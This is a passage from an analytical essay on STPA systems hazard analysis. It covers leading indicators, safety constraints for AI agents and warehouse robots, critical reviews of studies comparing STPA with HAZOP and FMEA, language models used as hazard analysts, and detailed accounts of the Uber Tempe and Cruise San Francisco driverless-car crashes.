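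Analysts need to repeat steps 3 and 4 for any new controller. Hong and colleagues planned to have an operator monitor their app on a dashboard. When they analysed this plan, they found nothing to ensure that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly, or keep looking after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and someone to check in with the operator every month.

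### Assumptions as warning signs

All these fixes depend on assumptions that may stop being true. A *leading indicator* is a sign of rising risk that appears before an accident. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that decades of work on general leading indicators, such as maintenance backlog, have brought little progress. She proposes that engineers record the assumptions behind their own design and check whether these still hold.

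Such checks might have found two warning signs before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, knew that its advice could conflict with an air traffic controller's. Using it safely depended on airlines training pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict, and on two controllers being on duty. Leveson and Thomas report that the airline had long not been training its pilots to do this, and that the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night.

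They distinguish *shaping actions*, which keep an assumption true, from *hedging actions*, which prepare for it to become false. A *signpost* is an event that should trigger a check. In the clinic, separate field names are a shaping action, a pharmacist's review of sampled orders is a hedging action, and a new model version from the supplier is a signpost. Each indicator should have a method, a time and a planned response, as in these examples:

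| Assumption | Check | When | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extractor and order writer use the amount fields in the same way | Run test prescriptions for drugs taken one, two, three and four times a day | Whenever anyone changes a model or its instructions | Stop automatic approval |
| Few flags mean few errors | Compare a random sample of approved orders with the consultations | Every week | Send every order to the pharmacist |
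| A pharmacist sees flagged orders in time | Measure how long they wait | Every day | Call in a second pharmacist |

Nobody can check every assumption all the time, so people have to choose which ones to check. Leveson is wary of choosing by estimated probability. The assumed rate of lithium-ion battery incidents on Boeing's 787 was one per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times that rate. Two incidents are too few to give a precise rate, but they are strong evidence that the assumed rate was too low.

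A warning is also useless if nobody acts on it. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the leak noted most of the practices that led directly to it, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them. The plant also lost an early warning when it turned off its refrigeration and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm. So that warnings lead to action, Leveson and Thomas want the response agreed in advance, and suggest giving the job to people outside the project. The accidents they cite show that someone could have checked the assumptions, but a company willing to ignore its own audit might not have responded to an indicator either.

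### Constraints in running AI systems

Several groups have tried to build constraints like the clinic's into AI systems, but most of this work is still at the design stage. Hong and colleagues wrote a position paper with one worked example. They used GPT-4o to suggest 10 to 15 possible controls for each hazard, and chose three hazards to pursue: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They then applied steps 3 and 4 to the data scientists who change the model or its instructions. One unsafe action was upgrading the model too early, which could happen if the data scientists trusted the new version without checking how it worked with the app's source of trail data. Hong and colleagues did not report testing the controls in a running app.

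Doshi and colleagues go further towards enforcement. They write rules for the tools that an AI agent may use, and a separate program would check every call before it takes effect, so the agent could not ignore the rules. Their calendar agent illustrates four kinds of rule:

- A blocklist forbids certain actions, such as putting private data in an email to someone with no right to it.
- A mustlist requires others, such as emailing every attendee after a meeting moves.
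- An allowlist lets safe actions go ahead without asking the user.
- A confirmation rule makes the agent ask first when a case is doubtful or the stakes are high.

They tested these rules only in a formal model, written in the language Alloy. Software searched all sequences of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found one that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. With the rules in place, the agent could still move a meeting and email the attendees.

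This result is stronger than successful trials would be, because the search covered every sequence within its limit. But it applies to the model, not to a working agent, and it assumes correct labels. If the calendar marked a medical appointment as public, the rule would let it through. Rules can also conflict, like the rows in a context table. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer might block all emails once the agent has read the calendar. The agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so this rule would seem to block the emails that the mustlist requires. They leave the program that would enforce the rules on real tool calls to future work.

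Some STPA-based rules are implemented in code. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* derives 29 principles for its hazard-analysis tool, 21 about the analysis the tool writes and eight about the machinery around the model. The tool enforces each principle at a specific point in its released code. This makes the principles easier to inspect than rules in a policy document, but the checks can still miss the errors they are meant to catch.

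The most detailed proposal for physical machines comes from Amazon Robotics. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to warehouse robots that work among people and travel at up to 2 metres a second. It lists nine unsafe control actions, including failing to send a stop command when a person is within braking distance.

Several of Negri's scenarios involve no broken part. In one, 15 people and eight other robots are in view, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds, above the proposed limit of 100 for a stop command, although each component is within its specification. In another, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and the delay rises from 22 milliseconds to 180. A robot at full speed would then travel 36 centimetres before the command arrived, instead of about 4. He does not say whether anyone measured these delays.

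His remedy is a *runtime safety supervisor*, a new controller between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It would check for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and gradual loss of accuracy, predict near-term risks, and slow or stop the robot. If the robot did not acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds, the supervisor would resend it up to three times. This addresses a scenario where radio interference blocks an emergency stop and the robot keeps moving.

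Negri's slides describe the design as satisfying all eight of its safety requirements, but this means only that some part of the design addresses each one. The performance figures, such as detecting at least 98 per cent of hazards, are targets. In March 2026 the analysis, design and simulation were still under way. Two trials were planned, one with 10 robots for 30 days and the other with 120 robots for six months, but Amazon had not yet scheduled them.

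## How well STPA performs against older methods

A good test of a hazard analysis is whether it finds the cause of an accident the analysts don't know about. Leveson considers Jamal and colleagues' (2022) study of a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of this kind between STPA and HAZOP. Computers and operators together controlled the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide. Before start-up, a HAZOP team that knew the design well produced 436 actions, and independent reviewers looked for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had not identified that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close whenever the methanator, another part of the plant, shut down.

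A separate team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before start-up and knowing nothing about the fire. According to Leveson, this team found the causes of the fire and the right corrective actions with less than half the people and time the HAZOP team used. Both teams found blocked and broken valves. The STPA team also found missing feedback, unsafe logic in the automation, and cases where an automatic shutdown could coincide with an operator's command to open a valve.

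HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team began, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on that accident. This seriously weakens the comparison. A fair test would use several plants, chosen by someone who did not know what either method had missed. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so we can't tell how many false leads came with the right one. The team could question people who knew the plant. Leveson says their answers were limited to material from before start-up, but someone who knew about the fire could have given an unintended hint. The team's unfamiliarity with the plant may have been a handicap, or it may have led them to question things that insiders took for granted.

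Leveson has reported a similar result from the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for electricity companies. The institute compared several methods on a nuclear plant's control system. Only STPA found a scenario that, unknown to the analysts, had already occurred at the plant, but this result also rests on a single event.

Neither study is clearly independent of STPA's developers. Leveson's reference for the fertilizer study garbles the authors' names, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, who developed STPA with her. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, list the Electric Power Research Institute among the organisations Thomas has advised. Other favourable results also involved STPA's developers. For example, Fleming and colleagues, working with Leveson, analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change height over oceans, and found 19 safety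 requirements that were missing from two official analyses. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, observe that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had created or helped to develop STPA.

### Two comparisons from outside MIT

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. Each group used each method on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS), and no two groups used the same method on the same system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software.

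| Average per group | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements listed | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of the right answers that someone finds. Here it means each method's share of the requirements that the three methods produced between them, so a requirement that every group missed doesn't lower any method's score. The three shares also add up to exactly 1. If two groups had both written that the doors must stay shut while the train moves, and the total had counted this once, the sum would be more than 1. Either no two groups wrote the same requirement for the same system, which is hard to believe, or the total counted duplicates separately, in which case the row mostly measures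 how long the lists were.

The second row has a different problem, in that the scoring probably favored STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types using NASA's software guidebook and Leveson's own list of control flaws, so an STPA group was working from much the same ideas as the people scoring it.

The differences in the first row are statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.021 between STPA and FMEA, but they come from only nine group reports. STPA took longest, and its groups used nearly all of the two hours, so some might have found more with extra time. Even so, they listed about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. Leveson says that in other industries STPA has cost less than standard methods, particularly once people are experienced. The experiment can't test this because only five students had any background in safety analysis and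 none had used STPA.

The students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. People at Stuttgart develop software for STPA, so they aren't neutral, but they are separate from Leveson's group.

Sulaman and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, that STPA and FMEA gave similar results when applied to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes. One researcher had already done the STPA analysis for an earlier paper. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems, did the FMEA from the same documents without reviewing the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time.

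The paper's diagram shows 13 hazards that both methods found, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found, but its table of individual hazards gives 11, 11 and eight. The table is probably right, because the percentages elsewhere in the paper fit groups of 11. By the table's count, the two methods together found 30 hazards, of which STPA found 22 and FMEA 19.

The types of hazard found partly support Leveson. STPA found all the component interaction hazards that FMEA found, plus two more. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as late or missing messages between components. But FMEA did well on software, where Leveson expects it to be weak. Five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found involved software errors. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the driver does little in this system.

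Each method had only one analyst, so differences in the results could come from the analysts as well as the methods. The analyst who did the STPA also decided which hazards matched, and when the FMEA analyst checked the list, he found a match that his colleague had missed. Many of the STPA entries describe commands that are missing or wrong, which Leveson would call unsafe control actions rather than hazards, so comparing their number with the number of rows in an FMEA table is rough at best. Still, this is the comparison least likely to be biased towards STPA by who ran it, and it found the smallest advantage for STPA.

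### Google's pilot

Google's evidence is about whether STPA is useful in ordinary engineering work. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, report that engineers at Google found seven critical flaws in 26 hours in a software design that Google had already approved and was ready to release. The design apparently concerned road disruptions on maps. Klein and Holthaus work at Google, and Thomas lists it among the organisations he has advised. The three say that finding the flaws later would have taken up weeks or months, and that STPA prevented an outage for every user in a region.

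This is evidence that STPA found something Google's usual review had missed, but nobody ran a second method on the design. Another 26 hours of careful reading, or a HAZOP, might have found the same flaws. It is also hard to check that STPA prevented an outage, because the outage never happened. A stronger claim in the same slides is that STPA has several times identified flaws that caused a major outage weeks later. Those would be real predictions, and Google could support the claim by publishing the dated analyses beside its incident reports. It would also have to include the flaws that analysts using STPA judged critical but that never caused trouble.

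### How much depends on the analyst

None of these comparisons had two teams apply STPA independently to the same system, so they can't show whether different analysts would find the same things. The method's own handbook offers a small sign that they might not. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked the links between hazards and losses in the handbook's examples. For radiation therapy, the handbook lists the hazard that someone other than the patient receives radiation, and the loss that a patient or someone else is injured, but doesn't connect them. If STPA's developers can overlook a link in a short example, other analysts will probably overlook some in a large one.

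Thomas has tried to leave less to the individual by sorting loss scenarios into four classes. Suppose an engineer at Google does not return a service to its previous version although the current one is harming users. The four classes are:

- The engineer receives correct information about the harm and still does not give the command.
- The information does not show the harm.
- The engineer gives the command, but the service never receives it.
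- The service receives the command but does not go back to the old version.

An analyst who works through all four classes knows where to look, but still has to think of the causes. In Thomas and colleagues' example of the last class, an engineer has made an emergency repair to a service by hand, so its state no longer matches the system's records. A safeguard against overwriting such repairs then blocks the return to the old version. Someone who didn't know about the safeguard would have trouble finding this scenario, whatever headings they used.

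In March 2025, SAE, an engineering standards body, published J3307, a more formal attempt at consistency. The standard sets out the steps and documents needed for a complete STPA. Government bodies and large companies had begun to require STPA, and they can use the standard to specify in a contract what a supplier must deliver.

Thomas and Young describe an audit that used the standard to assess a government-funded project. A talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, and the results had disappointed the sponsor. The auditors interviewed the people involved and scored the work on 70 items, from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed"). Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply. The team had used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of what the standard requires. Thomas and Young blame the lack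 of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the analysis. They acknowledge that the standard did not exist until March 2025, so the team can't have followed it for at least part of the project.

Thomas and Young also say that without the standard, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". But if good results count for STPA and bad ones are blamed on the team, no result can count against the method. Leveson similarly says that published comparisons with HAZOP often use inexperienced STPA teams. She may well be right about those teams, and nobody would judge HAZOP by people who had never done one. Neither she nor Thomas and Young say, though, what result from a competent team would change their minds.

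The audit scores are strong evidence that this team did not carry out STPA as the standard defines it, but weaker evidence that this is why the project disappointed its sponsor. Thomas and Young present no scores for successful projects, some of which might also do badly against a standard written after they began. The auditors also knew before they scored the project that it was in trouble. A better test, which J3307 makes possible, would be to score many analyses as soon as they are finished and then see whether the high-scoring ones predict later accidents better. If high-scoring analyses missed as many accidents as low-scoring ones, poor execution would not explain the misses.

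A manager choosing between STPA and other methods should include the cost of training and expert help. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching, a facilitator for the first project, and certified practitioners where the stakes are high. Both have a professional interest in this advice, since Thomas teaches and facilitates STPA and Young works as a consultant, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

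### Risk without probabilities

Risk analysts usually define risk by the probability and severity of a loss. Leveson instead defines it by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints". She gives no unit or scale for this power.

Her main reason is that the usual figures come from failure rates, and no table of past failures gives a probability for a missing software requirement. She also thinks teams calculate risk too late, after finishing most of the design, when a bad result means expensive changes and everyone has a reason to want a good one. Her example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the people assessing its safety had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for dangerous features.

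A risk analyst could reply that software still causes losses at some rate even if it never breaks, because it is used in varying situations. If 30 per cent of the invented clinic's prescriptions are for drugs taken more than once a day, the confusion over "dose" will make about 30 per cent of its directions wrong. The clinic could measure this rate by sampling orders, even though nothing in the software happens by chance. But the reply works only once someone has found the flaw or can watch the system in operation. Before that, Leveson is right that a total calculated from known failures will leave something out.

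Refusing to estimate also makes it harder to choose between repairs, because STPA does not rank what it finds. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA has a step for this and STPA doesn't. Suppose the clinic can afford one repair this month. It could stop multiplied doses, which affect about 40 orders a month, or make the dispensary report when tablets run out, since unreported shortages delay about one order a month. STPA treats both as valid loss scenarios and ranks neither higher. If the possible injuries are about equally bad, rough figures are enough to choose the first repair. Even if the first figure is five times too high and the second five times too low, the comparison is eight orders against five. A manager without any figures can't make this comparison, or tell when the remaining risk is small enough to stop spending money on it.

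Bad numbers can mislead too, and FMEA's ranking shows how. Sulaman and colleagues gave each failure three scores from 1 to 5 and multiplied them:

risk priority = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

A fault that stops the driver from taking over the brakes scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and an attacker posing as one of the car's sensors scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. Their estimated probabilities were 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, a factor of 1,000 apart, but their probability scores (the second number in each product) differ only by a factor of four. The paper admits that the result is sometimes misleading. It also defines the third scale so that a high score means easy to detect, but then uses a high score to mean hard to detect.

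This argument counts against a crude scale, but an analyst using STPA can still attach a probability to a loss scenario, with a range to show how uncertain it is. The range will often be wide, but a manager who has to choose between repairs will judge likelihood anyway, and it is better to write that judgement down so others can question it.

### Language models as analysts

STPA also produces a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each type per control action, and 320 loss scenarios. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to do the work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues' summary says that two earlier studies with older models found about half or less of the output correct.

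They gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of an aircraft's brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then labelled the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios, 49 out of 50, is too high to trust. The list of hazards in the prompt included some that the handbook gives for other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear plant, and the model tied 22 of its 50 scenarios to these. In one, a communication error prevents a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers labelled all 22 correct and useful, although the task was to analyse an aircraft's brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing that a scenario may link directly to a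 hazard without involving an unsafe control action. That is true, but the hazard still has to belong to the system under analysis. If these 22 are not counted as correct, the score falls to 27 out of 50, which is close to the earlier results.

Some of the aircraft scenarios are also poor. "Structural failure of aircraft wing results in loss of airframe integrity" is the kind of bare failure that Leveson and Thomas warn against, and it has nothing to do with the brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook during training. More importantly, nobody counted the scenarios the model missed. These matter more in a safety analysis than useless ones, because an engineer can delete a bad scenario in seconds but may never think of a missing one.

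Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out a whole analysis without human help, using STPA and another systems method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. Both models produced a lot of material quickly, but neither used systems thinking or built on its own answers to earlier prompts. The second fault is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

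*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, the 2026 study of a hazard-analysis tool, used newer models. The tool's software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model therefore can't overlook a combination, though it can still leave a controller out of the control structure at the start. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

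Checking whether two models agree was difficult. An early version of the tool compared the labels that models gave to their entries, and reported total disagreement when two models had only named the same controller differently. The later version ignores common words, divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts a score above 0.4 as a match. "Checker approves wrong amount" and "verifier accepts incorrect dose" would score zero despite their similar meaning. A comparison based on meaning raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Much of the apparent disagreement between models may therefore come from wording, and the same could be true when someone compares human analysts' lists by eye.

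The scoring has similar limits. The software checks whether an analysis covers a safety principle by searching for set patterns of words, which can appear even when the analysis doesn't address the principle. Its results agreed only weakly with those of a language model judge, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In an early trial, the tool's coverage of the principles for governing AI tools jumped to 100% when the researchers added those principles to the model's instructions. The jump disappeared when they repeated the test with the randomness controlled, and the model raised the most hazards related to governing AI tools when its instructions contained no principles.

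## Two driverless-car accidents

A driverless car contains a pipeline of models. Perception software finds the objects around the car and labels them, prediction software estimates where each will go, and planning software chooses the car's path and speed. Investigators have published second-by-second accounts of two accidents in which a car with such a pipeline hurt someone, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in San Francisco.

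### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software. A vehicle operator employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

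The car detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until it hit her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
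| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer round it, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. When the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually had the goal of travelling along it. The software therefore treated the walking woman as stationary after each change of label. Whenever a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel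 up the road, and at no point did it predict that she would cross.

Keeping the pedestrian's past positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a little history and still predicted that she would follow the lane. It also was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. People at Uber knew that pedestrians might do this, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

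### Why nothing braked in time

Uber's software classed a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. To prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber made the software hold back braking for one second in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the operator received no alert when the second began. After that second, the software would brake to its limits only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. At Tempe, braking to those limits couldn't prevent the collision, so the software planned only a gentle slowdown.

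The delay had a limited effect on the impact speed. Under Uber's limits, braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Uber later removed the delay and raised the second limit from 5 to 20. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed between 20 and 25 mph.

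The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the situation on a track with a dummy, and the car either missed it or slowed down greatly. After the crash, Uber resolved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority.

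That left the operator, whom Uber relied on to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

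The company had to make sure that operators did this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also wrote that "humans are very poor at" monitoring automation for failures.

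### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal and stopped in the road, blocked by oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and left the scene. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors.

Cruise commissioned a report on its conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees with some of the reports' conclusions.

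| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
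| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the collision detector registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The collision detector relied on the tracking software's estimate of where the woman was just before the impact. She was so close that the taxi's own body hid much of her from the lidar, a laser sensor that the tracking partly relied on, and the software kept losing track of her. As a result, the detector misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision.

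The label determined what the planner did next. According to Carrier Management (2024), the taxi could have made an emergency stop where it was. But the planner responded to a side impact by moving out of traffic to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. A second error made the move pointless. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb, but its software had not registered this.

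The woman was under the taxi, which dragged her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph and severely injured her. A camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never labelled or tracked them. Her body held the taxi back and made a wheel spin. The software treated this as a fault in the taxi's motion and slowed it to a stop. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

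Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could help a taxi in trouble. They connected within five seconds, but the taxi had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so they could not forbid it. Koopman thinks they knew about the dragging almost at once, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman argues persuasively, using Exponent's own figures, that braking when the woman entered the lane would have avoided hitting her at all. The software had also predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check for collisions between other road users. It is harder to say whether the taxi should have slowed earlier, because braking for every possible collision in the next lane creates its own risks.

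The regulators' main finding was about disclosure. Cruise says California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part, and Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone.

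### Sorting the causes

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Component below specification | The operator watched television against company rules. The perception software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. | The collision detector registered the wrong kind of impact. The software had the wrong lane. |
| Missing or wrong requirement | The design left out jaywalkers, discarded past positions when a label changed, and did not allow hard braking just to soften a crash. | Nothing kept the taxi still after it lost track of a person it might have hit. |
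| Unsafe interaction | The labels kept changing, and each change erased the evidence of her movement. The software held back braking for an operator whom it had not alerted. | The tracker lost the woman, so the detector chose the wrong label, so the planner drove off. The taxi moved before the remote staff connected. |

The first row is the most debatable. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure at San Francisco, and Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure at Tempe. Koopman calls such faults "functional insufficiencies", meaning that a part works as built but not well enough for the situation. On that view, the two software entries for San Francisco belong in the second row. Which row is right depends on what anyone had specified, which is hard to establish for a learned component.

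It is also uncertain how to classify the operator's role. She broke a clear rule, so she did not meet her specification. But if people are as bad at monitoring automation as the NTSB says, requiring one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours was wrong from the start. After the crash, the company addressed both possibilities by returning to two operators and adding a camera system that chimes when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

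The erased positions could go in either of the last two rows. Discarding them would do little harm if labels seldom changed, so the danger came from combining the discard rule with a classifier that often changed them. Uber removed the danger by changing only the rule, which is a reason to call the rule a wrong requirement.

### Eight methods on one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash in order to recommend one for a proposed British body that would investigate road collisions. One of the eight was CAST, which works through the control structure one controller at a time.

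| Method | What it brought out | What it missed or handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, a timeline with a row for each person or machine | The order of events, including the changing labels | Management and regulators |
| Fault tree | Three conditions that had to coincide: she crossed there, the emergency braking was off, and the operator reacted late | Interactions between parts; their description doesn't mention the wrong labels |
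| Bow-tie, with causes on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | Each threat and the defence that should have stopped it | Interactions, policy and regulation |
| HFACS, a checklist of human and organisational failures | Too many tasks for one operator; no check for risky behaviour | Government and regulators |
| FRAM, a map of functions whose normal variation can combine | Seven of 13 functions varied from what safety required | Government and regulators |
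| EAST, linked networks of tasks, information and people | Weak points in all three networks, such as an operator without warnings | Produces complicated diagrams |
| AcciMap, a chart of decisions at each level of society | 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards down to the phone | Drift over time, and the reasons behind decisions |
| CAST | Flaws at every level, including Volvo's permission to disable its braking | Environmental factors, and relationships that aren't hierarchical |

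Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. They rated the methods themselves, and they acknowledge that two of their four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen, whose work AcciMap is based on. But Stanton helped create EAST and did not recommend it. The same people applied all eight methods and knew the facts each time, so the comparison can't show which method would have led an investigator to find those facts.

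The evidence limited all eight analyses more than the choice of method did. Stanton and colleagues had only the NTSB's short preliminary report and news articles. None of their written accounts mentions the discarded positions or the one-second delay, which are central to the final report. They describe the road as unlit, but NTSB investigators found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough for an attentive operator to see her. They also assume that Uber's software tried to use Volvo's disabled system, but it had its own braking and held it back. They concluded from the CAST analysis that the failures were mainly in control, not feedback. The final report casts doubt on that conclusion because it describes recordings that supervisors rarely watched, an alert that came too late, and tracking data that the software discarded.

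### Where the control loop fits

Leveson's idea of a process model fits both crashes well. Each planner gave commands for the wrong situation. Uber's suited a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and Cruise's suited a knock from the side. STPA's four types of unsafe control action also cover both crashes, since Uber's software didn't command braking when it was needed and Cruise's commanded the car to pull over when that was dangerous. The control loops above the cars fit the theory just as easily, with a supervisor who doesn't watch the recordings and a regulator who doesn't see the whole video.

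Perception is harder to represent in a control structure. An ordinary sensor reports a quantity, such as a height or a temperature, and an analyst can ask whether the reading is missing, late or wrong. Uber's perception software had the woman's position almost the whole time but misclassified her, and that label changed which rules the rest of the software applied to her. A diagram that shows perception as one box sending "feedback" to a planner hides this problem, so the analyst has to draw the label and the position as separate signals and show which of them each later part uses.

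The process model is also hard to locate in these cars. In Leveson's examples it is a few variables in one controller, but here the tracker, predictor, collision detector and planner each held part of it, and those parts could be inconsistent. The Cruise car's cameras showed the woman's legs while its planner was acting as if the collision were a side impact. An analyst would do better to examine what each component holds and what happens to the others when one loses an object.

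An analyst can ask how a planner handles a classifier's mistakes without knowing why the classifier makes them. Before either crash, someone could have asked what the planner does if an object's label changes five times in three seconds, or if a pedestrian vanishes just in front of the bumper. In the Uber case, the design contained the answer. STPA can't tell engineers how often such events happen or which pedestrians the software will mislabel, so they need test data for that. These two cases also don't show that STPA would have prompted the questions, because everyone who has applied the control loop to them already knew the outcome.

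## Failures between language models in one system

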